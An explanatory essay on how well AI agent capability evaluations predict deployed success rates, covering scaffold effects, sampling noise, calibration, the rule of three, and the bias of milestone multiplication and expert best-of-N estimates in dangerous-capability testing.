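# Do capability evaluations predict how often deployed AI agents succeed?

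## What is being estimated, and what would make the estimate calibrated?

An AI agent is a language model with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold prompts the model, carries out the commands in its replies, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back. It repeats this until the work ends or a limit stops it. In an evaluation, testers give the agent a task in a controlled environment and score the result. Companies use the scores to choose products, and AI developers and governments use them to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. In both cases, people tend to treat the score as a forecast of how often the agent will succeed once deployed.

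*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a small example that illustrates the terms. A website's login wrongly admits visitors who leave the password field empty, and the agent has to find and repair the faulty code. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt counts as a success. In this example, the grader consists mainly of two automatic tests, one that submits an empty password and one that submits no password at all, and the site has to refuse both. The agent's own closing message that it has fixed the login does not affect the result.

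Language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Suppose the agent makes 100 complete attempts to repair the login and succeeds in 60. Its end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts at the whole task that reach the goal, is 60%. More precisely, this is its test success rate, because the attempts took place in the evaluation's own environment, with the evaluation's tools, budget and grader.

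### Whose success rate is it?

A 60% success rate at repairing such faults depends on more than the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a success probability only for a fixed agent configuration, a fixed task and a fixed grader, as the average pass-or-fail verdict over all the ways the run could go. Across many tasks, the overall rate also depends on how often each task comes up. In the paper's example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a hard task and 0.8 on an easy one. If the easy task comes up a quarter of the time, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If it comes up three quarters of the time, the same agent's rate is 0.65.

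An agent's measured success rate can also depend on its budget. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) ran agents on puzzles and short programming jobs, allowed 30 messages per attempt, and counted anything unfinished by then as a failure. A higher limit might have turned some of those failures into successes.

The effect of the scaffold is less settled. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on software faults. One older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 33.6% under one scaffold and 53.6% under another. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that range may come from the difference between the two models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes much newer models, and none of its three alternative scaffolds raised any model's single-attempt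 success on 58 chains of coding work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 coding tasks under three scaffolds each. The task explains 32% of the variance in pass-or-fail verdicts, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

That last figure can reflect a real shift in the average even though it is small, because single verdicts are so noisy. The difference between two scaffolds that score 47.5% and 52.5% on the same tasks would account for 0.25% of the variance in verdicts. One of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the other two.

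*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Its estimates range from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing scientific results. The low figure is very uncertain (its 95% interval reaches 0.577) because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Still, the scaffold probably matters a lot on some tests and little on others, and an evaluator who has tried only one scaffold can't tell which kind of test it is.

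*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests that a scaffold can affect success by changing how an agent works. With the same model, agents repaired existing code directly 82% of the time under one scaffold and 49% of the time under another. On the 26 tasks with both direct repairs and rewrites, the repairs succeeded 96% of the time and the rewrites 68%.

To find the best a model can do, evaluators adjust its prompts, tools, computing time and number of samples, and sometimes train it further. This process is called capability elicitation. If it is done poorly, the model's success rate will be low partly because of the evaluator's weak effort.

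### Two links from a cheap score to real use

Full attempts are expensive, and on hard tasks most of them fail, so evaluators often measure a proxy instead: success rates on subtasks (which the milestone method multiplies together), the amount of expert help the agent needs, or the score on an automatically graded benchmark. Two conditions must hold for a proxy result to support a claim about real-world performance.

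For the estimate to be calibrated, the proxy must match the test success rate, which is the rate the evaluators would have found if they had run the whole task many times. This is the proxy link. The test success rate must then match the deployed success rate, which is the share of complete attempts that succeed in real use, judged by the outcome that matters there. This deployment link depends on a transport assumption, which is that the probabilities measured in the test also hold in deployment, or at least bound the probabilities there.

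Either the proxy link or the deployment link can fail in the login example. Suppose evaluators find that the agent locates the faulty file in 60% of attempts and, when started from the right file, writes a correct repair in 50%. They multiply these rates to estimate a 30% success rate. But full runs succeed 60% of the time because the agent often repairs the login without touching that file, so the proxy link has failed. When a company then deploys the agent, the agent's repairs still pass the two password tests 60% of the time, but engineers discard half of those repairs because they lock out customers who sign in through another service. The deployed success rate is 30%, compared with 60% in the full runs, so the deployment link has failed as well.

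The errors in this invented example cancel, so the 30% forecast matches the 30% outcome and the proxy appears to work. The links need to be checked separately because, if only one of the errors occurred on the next task, the forecast would be wrong, and someone who had seen only the earlier match would have no reason to expect it.

Part of the difficulty in predicting deployed success arises before an agent is deployed. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This is because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, more attempts at the same tasks can make the benchmark average arbitrarily precise, but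 they add no information about untried tasks and can't correct an unrepresentative mix. Even the wider population of similar questions may not closely resemble a company's actual work.

### Bias, noise and calibration

An evaluation estimates the true success rate, p. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, bias would be the gap between the average estimate and p, and variance would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. If evaluators make N independent full runs and report the share that succeed, the bias is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. At p = 60%, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 15 percentage points with 10 runs, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000.

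Noise of this size is easy to mistake for a real effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o went from solving 10 of 15 tasks to solving 6 when a single scaffold setting changed, but a paired test could not rule out chance. Scores on larger tests vary less, though an average doesn't show which tasks the variation comes from. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reran an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks, and its score moved by 1.17 points. Across eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all of the variation came from the other 35.

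More data reduces variance but not bias. Selecting the highest score can also introduce bias, even when each measurement is fair. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated 100 leaderboards with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software faults. The top entry's score overstated its true mean by 1.41 points on average, because the top-scoring agent tends to be both good and lucky.

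Evaluators usually report an interval with their estimate. Interval coverage is how often such intervals contain the true rate, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. If the estimate is biased, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value, so coverage gets worse. When Højmark and colleagues judged each attempt's success by its final answer alone, the 97.5% intervals around their milestone estimates missed the success rate from full runs on seven of ten tasks.

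Calibration is how closely estimated success rates match observed rates, across tasks and from rare to near-certain success. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes the ideal as a forecast probability that exactly equals the true probability of the outcome. The usual check is a calibration plot, which has a dot for each task, with the estimated rate on one axis and the observed rate on the other. Perfect estimates lie on the diagonal, and dots that all fall on one side of it show a consistent bias.

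Chatterjee and Barber also point out that nobody can guarantee an accurate estimate of the expected calibration error, the standard summary of these gaps, without making assumptions about the data. Much of the difficulty is that most forecasts concern one-time events. Agent evaluators, however, can rerun the same task a hundred times and measure its success rate directly.

They should use that advantage, because calibration on average is a weak requirement. In the earlier example, the two tasks have success rates of 20% and 80%, and the overall rate is 35%. A forecaster who says 35% every time is calibrated in the usual sense, since the agent succeeds in 35% of the cases where the forecast is 35%, but the forecast is wrong for both tasks.

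The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If the true rate is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for forecasting the wrong rate. The forecaster who always says 35% gets 0.2275, and one who knows each task's rate gets 0.16.

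The score barely penalizes large relative errors when success is rare, which matters for safety work. If the true rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.01%, the estimate is ten times too low, but the penalty is less than one millionth. For rare successes, evaluators also have to look at the ratio between the estimated and true rates.

### Right order, wrong rates

Suppose an evaluation of three agents gets every rate exactly twice too high.

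| Agent | True rate | Estimated rate | Brier score with the true rate | Brier score with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The ranking is perfect, so a buyer can use it to choose the best agent. But a buyer who plans around a 90% success rate for agent A will see it fail on more than half of its jobs. For that agent, an uninformed forecast of 50% would have had a much better Brier score (0.25).

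Hardy and colleagues formalize the same distinction with two reliability coefficients, one for rankings and one for absolute scores. An easier set of tasks, or a scaffold that helps all models equally, raises every score without changing the ranking, so it counts as error only in the coefficient for absolute scores. On all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results, absolute scores were less reliable than rankings. On several, the reliability of absolute scores stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues advise against using those benchmarks for absolute scoring.

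These coefficients measure the differences between models relative to the error, so a group of very similar models will produce a low value even when each score is fairly precise. A low coefficient therefore doesn't give the size of the error in percentage points. It does mean that a good ranking is no evidence that the rates are accurate. Safety thresholds depend on those rates, for example whether an agent can do a task more than 10% of the time.

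Nor can one take the ranking for granted. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), switching scaffolds sometimes reversed the order of models within a benchmark.

### Full runs as the yardstick, and their price

To check a proxy, evaluators need something to check it against, and complete runs of the whole task are the natural choice. Højmark and colleagues treat them as simple Monte Carlo estimation: repeat a random process and count. The count needs no theory of how the task divides into steps, and it is unbiased for the test success rate. (For the deployed success rate it is unbiased only if the transport assumption holds.)

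Success rates are hard to estimate when success is rare. If each run succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, which is 2 runs at 50%, 100 at 1%, and 10,000 at 0.01%. A single success gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Reducing the typical error to a quarter of the rate takes about 16/p runs when p is small, or roughly 1,600 runs at 1%.

Few evaluations come near that. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full set of nine benchmarks at more than $47,000, and that data rarely includes repeated attempts at the same task by the same model and scaffold. With only one attempt, a task's estimated success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

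Often every trial fails, but the result still limits how high the success rate could plausibly be. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still plausible given the result. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

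| Runs, all failed | Upper bound by 3/n | Exact upper bound | Chance of seeing this if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.004% |

Ten straight failures are compatible with an agent that succeeds one time in four. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs has a more than one-in-three chance of failing all of its next hundred. When every run fails, lowering the upper bound on the success rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs. For each of the 83 tasks that Nguyen's agent never solved in eight runs, the exact 95% upper bound is 31%.

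The rule assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. It also assumes that the task is sound, and Anthropic warns that with the strongest models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. A thousand failures on such a task would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the agent's chance of guessing that location.

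### Who pays for which error

Two people might care about the faulty login in the earlier example. One runs the website and wants an agent to repair such faults. The other works on security and wants to know whether an agent could find such faults in other people's websites and use them to break in.

An overestimate harms the website owner. If the evaluation gives a success rate of 90% and the true rate is 60%, about 80 of 200 repairs will be bad, when the owner expected 20. An owner who trusted the estimate enough to stop reviewing the work will put those bad repairs online. An underestimate does this owner much less harm, mainly by leading them to check work unnecessarily or not use a helpful tool.

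For the security evaluator, an underestimate is the worse error. Estimating a success rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 3% can lead a developer to release a model without safeguards it needed. The difference in the chance of at least one success can be even larger for someone who can make many attempts. Højmark and colleagues stress that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable on dangerous tasks. An overestimate leads to unnecessary restrictions, which do some harm but which a developer can usually reverse.

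The security evaluator needs an upper bound on the true success rate, while the website owner needs a lower bound. The evaluation that doubled every rate would work tolerably well for the security evaluator, since an agent it puts at 1% succeeds only 0.5% of the time. But the owner who hired agent A based on the same evaluation would get 45 working logins out of every 100 after planning for 90.

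## Does multiplying subtask success rates give the right answer?

Measuring a low success rate directly takes many full runs because successes are rare. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a milestone method to estimate low success rates with fewer full runs. The method divides a task into ordered subtasks, measures how often the agent completes each one, and multiplies those rates.

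In one of their tasks, the agent must set up a Bitcoin wallet. The milestones are downloading the wallet software, creating a wallet and generating an address. Evaluators start the agent from the beginning several times and count how often it downloads the software. They then start it from a state they have prepared, with the software already installed, and count how often it creates a wallet. Finally, they start it with a wallet already created and count how often it generates an address. If the three rates were 50%, 20% and 50%, the estimated success rate for the whole task would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%.

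*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of the DeepMind results. It says that in such a chain, the agent must not be able to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

### Why the product can be exact

Multiplying subtask success rates gives the exact answer if each rate is conditional, the chance of completing a step when all the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates can give a very inaccurate answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin flip. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is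 still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

Multiplying conditional rates avoids these errors. In the version where both steps need heads, the second step always succeeds once the first has, so the calculation is 50% × 100%, which gives the correct 50%. An agent's early mistakes tend to make later ones more likely, so its steps probably resemble this version more often than the other. When they do, multiplying overall rates underestimates how often the agent completes the whole task.

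Multiplying subtask success rates can underestimate how often an agent succeeds at the whole task, even when the product is presented as an upper bound. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents stay within the permissions a job requires, measures how often a model selects the right skill and, separately, how often it uses the right tools when given that skill. It multiplies the two scores, gets less than 15% for every model, and calls the product an optimistic upper bound because a wrong skill would cause further errors. But if a model succeeds on the same 35% of requests at both stages, the product is about 12% while the true rate is 35%. *FORTIS* uses different requests for the two stages, so its scores can't rule this out.

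The milestone method measures conditional success rates by starting agents from prepared states. The measured rates are correct only if those states resemble the situations that agents reach when they complete the earlier milestones themselves.

### The interval and the gain in precision

Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times at each milestone. With so few runs, the agent never succeeded at some milestones, and multiplying the raw success rates would then give zero. They therefore used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a uniform prior that treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and updates it on the results. After s successes in n runs, the average of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so a milestone that the agent failed all ten times counts as 1/12, or 8.3%.

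To get an interval for the whole task, a computer can draw one plausible success rate for each milestone, multiply the draws, and repeat this thousands of times. The 97.5% upper bound is the value that 97.5% of the products fall below. With ten runs per milestone, the prior strongly affects the estimate. An agent that fails all ten runs at each milestone of a two-milestone task gets an average estimate of 1/144, or 0.7%, even if it could never complete either milestone.

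Multiplying subtask success rates is attractive because the estimate has lower variance than one from full runs. If an agent completes each of a task's two milestones 1/20 of the time, it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts, or 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and only about five reach the second. The typical error of the estimate is 0.5 percentage points, twice the rate itself. If evaluators instead make 100 runs at each milestone and multiply the two success rates, the typical error is about 0.16 points, and the variance is lower by a factor of about 9.5.

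The two methods use roughly the same resources, because a run at one milestone covers only part of the task. The comparison slightly favors the milestone method, because evaluators could stop each full run as soon as it failed a milestone. They could then do nearly twice as many full runs with the same resources, and the milestone method's advantage would be about fivefold.

Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the full-run estimate when every milestone is necessary and gets as many runs as the full task would. Adding milestones helps less and less. For the task that succeeds once in 400 attempts, four equally hard milestones would cut the variance about 27-fold, eight about 43-fold and sixteen about 53-fold.

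### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method for bias on ten tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on six and GPT-3.5-turbo on the other four. In one task, the agent follows a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. In another, it works out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which should favour the milestone method.

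The researchers made 100 full runs of each task. The prompt told the agent to submit intermediate answers at set points, so that a program could check the milestones. For the milestone estimate, they used the same prompt and ran the agent 100 times up to its first submission. They saved the text of each successful run and the number of messages it had left. For each later milestone, they ran the agent 100 more times, each time resuming from a randomly chosen saved run and continuing to the next submission. These starting states came from the agent's own work unless it had never completed the milestone, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used human-written solutions.

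The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. Strict grading makes the method's assumptions true by definition, so it tests little more than the sampling and the multiplication. Outcome grading also tests the assumptions, and it is closer to what an agent's users would care about.

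| Task (number of milestones) | Model | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper bound | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script (2) | GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| debugging_program (2) | GPT-3.5 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| marathon_pace (2) | GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| collatz_sequence (3) | GPT-4o | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
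| secret_santa (3) | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| scavenger_hunt (5) | GPT-4o | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| food_sales (2) | GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| fibonacci_square (3) | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| freon_volume (2) | GPT-4o | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| double_then_double (8) | GPT-3.5 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the method did well. The milestone estimates averaged 44.4% and the full runs 46.1%, so the estimates were about 2 percentage points too low, which could easily be chance. Only one of the ten tasks, agent_script, fell outside its interval. Under outcome grading, the full runs averaged 58.2%, so the estimates were about 14 points too low, and seven of the ten tasks fell outside their intervals.

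Because the same runs received both grades, about 12 of those 14 points must come from runs that reached the right final answer without passing every milestone in order. In scavenger_hunt, 33 of the 79 successful runs did this.

### How solid is "seven of ten"?

The full-run rates are also estimates, each from only 100 runs. If the full-run rate is about as noisy as the milestone estimate, it will exceed the 97.5% upper bound about 8% of the time even when the method has no bias. Noise could therefore easily explain one such miss in ten tasks, but seven is far too many to explain this way.

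However, some of the seven are very close to the bounds. The outcome-graded rate for marathon_pace is 1.8 points above the upper bound, with a typical error of 4.3 points. For collatz_sequence, the gap is 0.7 points and the typical error is also 4.3. Both gaps are smaller than the typical error, so neither task shows that the method failed.

Four others are clear misses. The rate exceeds the bound by 31 points in scavenger_hunt, 26 in freon_volume and 11 in food_sales, with typical errors of 4, 3 and 2 points respectively. In agent_script the gap is only 2.7 points, but if the true rate were at the upper bound of 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 runs would happen less than 1% of the time. The gap in secret_santa is 8 points, or 1.6 times the typical error, which makes it a probable miss.

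The direction of the bias is better established than the count. All ten milestone estimates were below the outcome-graded rates. If each were equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

The size of the bias on hard tasks is much less certain. The method is meant for tasks that agents almost never complete, but nine of these ten had strict success rates of 20% or more. The exception, agent_script, had the largest relative error, with an estimate of 0.1% against an observed 3%. That is a thirtyfold underestimate, but it depends on three successful runs. The models are also old and weak by 2026 standards. (On the same tasks, expert best-of-N, which uses an expert's choices among the agent's proposed actions, did even worse.)

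### Successes that the milestones leave out

Many runs succeeded without passing the milestones in order, partly because the order is sometimes arbitrary. For example, one of DeepMind's tasks, building a product, lists signing up for a data service before installing Flask, a tool for making websites, but an agent could do either first.

An agent can also take a route that the evaluators didn't foresee. The evaluators' solution to one maths problem used kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes the agent completes a milestone but gets no credit because it didn't submit its progress or used the wrong syntax. The published rates don't separate these submission errors from alternative routes, so the 14-point shortfall partly reflects how the researchers checked the milestones.

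Agents can skip some milestones. In one of the ten tasks, a subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous milestones could still guess correctly one time in 12. Guessing matters more when the intended route is harder. Suppose everything after this subtask is easy, and the agent guesses whenever it can't solve the subtask properly. If it solves the subtask properly 60% of the time, guessing adds about 3 points to its success rate. If it does so just 1% of the time, guessing adds about 8 points, and the true rate is about nine times the milestone estimate.

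This is worrying for safety evaluations because the planned route through a dangerous task is often very hard. A modest shortcut then accounts for most of the successes, and the milestone method excludes those successes. Even when everything else goes right, the method estimates the success rate along only one route, which is a lower limit on the overall success rate. The 97.5% upper bound applies only to that route.

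### Where should the agent start?

Alternative routes make the estimate too low, but the prepared states can make it too low or too high. In the agent_script task, the agent has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality solutions. When the researchers resumed from these solutions, the overall estimate was 0.1%. When they reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

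About 7% of runs passed the first milestone, so these figures imply that the agent completed the second milestone more than half the time when it started from the human's solution, but only 1% or 2% of the time when it started from its own. The choice of starting state changed the final estimate by a factor of roughly forty.

It isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth. The strict success rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the upper bound of the lower estimate, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time. An agent with a true rate of 4.3% would succeed at most once about 7% of the time. The researchers described agent_script as a significant outlier because even a 99.99% interval around the milestone estimate excluded 1%. But that interval was also too narrow, because it treated the 100 resumed runs as independent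 when they all came from the same seven starting points.

Resuming from the agent's own successful runs is better in principle, because those are the states it would actually continue from. But hard tasks produce few or no such runs, so evaluators have to write the solution themselves.

Starting an agent from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones can make later ones look easier than they would be in a full run, because the agent doesn't have to work from its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors. The effect was weaker in models that reason at length before answering, so it may matter less for recent agents. Human-written solutions can also lower the estimate, for example if the agent would have built the earlier parts in a way that it finds easier to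 extend.

One way to avoid the problem is to use no prepared states. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system for building simulated computer networks on which to test hacking agents, calculates the chance of reaching a later stage only from the full runs that reached an earlier one. Multiplying these conditional rates gives a sound estimate of the overall success rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to measure rare successes. If 100 runs start, 20 reach the first stage and 2 of those finish, the product is 20/100 × 2/20, or 2%, the same as a simple count gives. *RangeFactory* also notes that if agents do badly at later stages, full runs alone can't separate the difficulty of those stages from the difficulty of keeping track of a long job. Separating the two would take extra runs from a standard starting point.

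### Longer chains and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-task experiment with newer models. The closest later test is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from Postman, a company that makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The benchmark chains up to 20 subtasks in simulated services, where agents have to do things like renew an expired login and resend a rejected request. Each subtask also exists as a separate task that starts from the state a successful run had reached by that point, so its success rate is much like a milestone rate.

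The researchers gave 19 models five attempts at every task, then multiplied the success rates on individual subtasks to predict how often the models would complete whole chains. For chains of two subtasks, the average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate, although large errors in individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

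Averaging subtask success rates across models before multiplying them could have produced part of such a gap. If one model completes 99% of subtasks and another 85%, their average is 92%, which gives a predicted success rate of 19% for a chain of 20 subtasks. But the two models would complete 82% and 4% of these chains, an average of 43%. Wan and colleagues avoided this mistake by multiplying the rates separately for each model and world.

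Much of the gap probably has the same cause as in the ten-task experiment. To pass a chain, an agent only has to get the final subtask right, along with the earlier subtasks that the outcome depends on. Efficient agents skipped some of the others. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues also suspect that success is correlated within a run, so that an agent that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the rest. They didn't measure how much each explanation contributes.

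The 74.4% comes from nine worlds and excludes two others in which no model completed the longest chain. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. The exclusion can't explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of the 20-subtask chains across all eleven worlds, about twice the 35% predicted from its average subtask success rate. Still, eleven worlds is a small sample, and the 90% interval around GPT-5.5's rate runs from 45.5% to 90.9%. The test also covers only common successes, so it provides no direct evidence about an agent that completes a task once in a thousand attempts.

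### Tasks that suit the method

The Bitcoin wallet task is a good candidate for multiplication. An agent can't generate an address before it has a wallet, or create the wallet before it has the software, and it's hard to think of another way to do the job. For a task like this, the milestone method should give a more precise estimate than full runs at the same cost.

Multiplying subtask success rates is even better suited to Towers of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses to test very long sequences of steps. Every agent follows the same fixed strategy, so the correct input and output of each step are known in advance. The researchers could therefore measure the error rate on a random sample of steps and use it to predict the whole system's success before paying for a full run. The error rate stayed stable as they added disks, which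 supports using it to predict success on longer puzzles.

Most tasks of interest for safety don't have a fixed sequence of steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a task in which the agent fixes several bugs that have no natural order. Another METR task, building a website for playing hexagonal chess, allows many different designs, and starting the agent from a prepared state would commit it to one of them. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for a task about a computer worm that uses a language model, because the right steps depended on what that model could do.

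Evaluators who use milestones may also favor tasks that are easy to check. A prompt that lists the intermediate results to submit reveals part of the plan, and planning may be the hardest part of some dangerous projects. Højmark and colleagues used the same prompt for the full runs, so their comparison is fair, but both rates could be higher than an agent would achieve without those hints.

Subtask results are more reliable for finding out where an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information it had found earlier, but the checkpoints showed that most of its failed runs ended before it found that information. This helps an evaluator understand what would make the agent more dangerous, even without an accurate estimate of how often it completes the whole attack.

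## Can the amount of expert help an agent needs be turned into a success rate?

The milestone method gives little information when an agent fails every attempt at a milestone. For those cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, in which an expert steers the agent by choosing among actions the agent proposes. The evaluators then convert the amount of steering into a probability of success.

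In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on this work, Phuong (2024) said the aim was a fairly continuous measure of how much help an agent needs. Evaluators could plot this measure for successive models and predict when models will gain an ability, which they can't do from results that record only failure.

### From choices to bits to a probability

Each time the agent has to act, the evaluators sample N possible actions from the model, remove duplicates, and sort the rest from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and takes the first action they expect to make progress. If that action is in position i, the evaluators record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

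The formula comes from information theory, where naming an option with probability P takes −log₂(P) bits. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the expert's choice is in position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and fall more slowly than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. To get a success rate, the evaluators convert the bits for each step back into a probability, 1/(i(i + 1)), and multiply these probabilities together.

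Suppose an agent repairs the faulty login from the earlier example in three steps.

| Step | Position of the chosen action | Bits of help | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| Write the repair | 4 | 4.3 | 1/20 |
| Test the repair | 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| Whole task | | 7.9 | 1/240 |

The estimated success rate is 1/240, or about 0.4%. This estimate depends heavily on the probabilities assumed for each position, which were chosen for convenience rather than measured from how often agents succeed.

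### The correct weight

Højmark and colleagues point out that the method resembles importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. Importance sampling draws samples from an altered process in which the event is common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. An outcome x with probability p(x) in the original process and q(x) in the altered one gets the weight p(x)/q(x). For example, if a reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 originally and 1 in 2 after the alteration, each occurrence counts as 0.002. Half the samples contain the reply, so the average over all samples is 0.001, the original probability.

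With the correct weight, this works for language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of several models to make harmful replies more common, and weighted each reply by p(x)/q(x). The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every reply the original can. It matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but only for single replies, not long agent tasks.

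In expert best-of-N, the expert's choices change how often the agent takes each action. Suppose 30% of the actions an agent proposes at some step are useful, and the expert picks one of those at random. Each useful action is then taken 1/0.3 times as often as it would be without the expert, so the correct weight is the share of useful actions, 0.3. If every action is useful, the correct weight is 1. But the method never gives a weight above 1/2, so even a step that always succeeds cuts the estimate by at least half.

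The error is smaller on hard steps. If the list were long and in random order, the method's weight would average out as follows:

| Share of actions that are useful (correct weight) | Average weight under expert best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

On average, then, the method is most wrong about steps that agents find easy, and long tasks usually have many of those. With only a few runs, the method will usually give hard steps too low a weight as well. When 10% of actions are useful, the first useful one is typically around position 7 on the list, which gives a weight of 1/56, or 1.8%. The average weight is 8.3%, mainly because the first action on the list is useful in one run in ten.

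Sorting by probability changes these figures and can cause errors in the other direction. If only one action in ten is useful but that action is the most probable, the method gives the step a weight of 1/2 when the correct weight may be closer to 1/10.

### Could a different formula convert the bits?

Højmark and colleagues argue that no general formula can turn the amount of expert help into a success rate. Suppose an easy task takes 3 bits of help and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard task takes 13 bits and succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the easy task is extended so that the agent must also print "hello world" ten times at the end, as ten separate steps, each step adds one bit, because choosing the first action on the list counts as one bit. The success rate stays at about 90%. Both tasks now take 13 bits, so a formula that uses only the number of bits must give them the same success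 rate.

Real evaluations do contain steps like these. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that tasks often include scripted setup actions that always succeed.

The position of the first useful action doesn't show how many of the other actions were useful, and the success rate depends on that. Counting a useful action in first position as no expert help would solve the "hello world" problem, but it would also treat the step as certain to succeed, even if the other nine actions on the list would have ruined the run. Højmark and colleagues expect a different set of assumed probabilities to help only slightly.

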